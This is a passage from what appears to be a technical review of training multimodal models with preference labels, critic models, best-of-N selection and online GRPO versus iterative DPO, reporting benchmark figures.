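|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| 40,000 preference labels | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| 70,000 questions with known answers | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Known answers, then preference labels | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training on preference labels improved the model's answers almost as much as training on known answers did. Training on known answers alone made the model worse at judging responses, which is a risk for any method that uses the trained model to rank its own responses.

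Part of the benefit comes from learning to reason before answering. Rewarding the format alone raised the average on image reasoning from 42.1 to 43.9, about half of the full gain to 45.8. But it lowered the average on general questions about images, while full training raised it, so the model must also have learned something about reading pictures from the labels. Supervised training on the same 40,000 pairs, with GPT's reasons included, slightly lowered the overall average.

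The labels came from people and GPT-4V, so this is not self-improvement either. Answering performance peaked at around step 350 of 400 and then declined, which may be a sign of over-optimisation. The MMHal-Bench score rose only from 3.80 to 3.86, whereas three rounds of DPO with the original LLaVA-Critic had raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 3.19 to 3.91.

The trained model could also choose among 128 of its own answers, which raised its score on the mathematics test MathVision from 30.6 to 44.1. At least one of the 128 answers was correct for 97.7 per cent of the questions, though many of those must have been lucky guesses. A check against known answers can find every correct answer, but the model, acting as critic, chose a wrong one for more than half of the questions that had a correct answer available.

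### Is online training better than iterative DPO?

These studies do not directly compare checkable answers with written rubrics. InternVL3.5's team reports that MPO followed by GSPO beats either stage alone, but its MPO stage uses stored answers and does not repeat the cycle of sampling, ranking and training. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compares DPO and GRPO separately with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.1 points on average, and by 4.3 on charts and reading text. DPO showed a similar pattern, but the paper does not compare DPO with GRPO directly.

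Yang and colleagues show that online training also works with learned preferences. They used GRPO for 500 steps on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers to each. Molmo2-4B improved at conversation, as reported earlier, and kept its performance on 24 standard image and video tests. When a reward model scored each answer separately, performance fell on several of those tests and training often failed to stabilise. Online training therefore still needs a good judge, and it may make a poor one more harmful.

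A direct comparison would give iterative DPO and GRPO the same starting model, questions, reward and number of sampled answers. It would also need a version of DPO with many short rounds, because the main practical difference between the methods may be how often the model writes new answers rather than which loss it uses.
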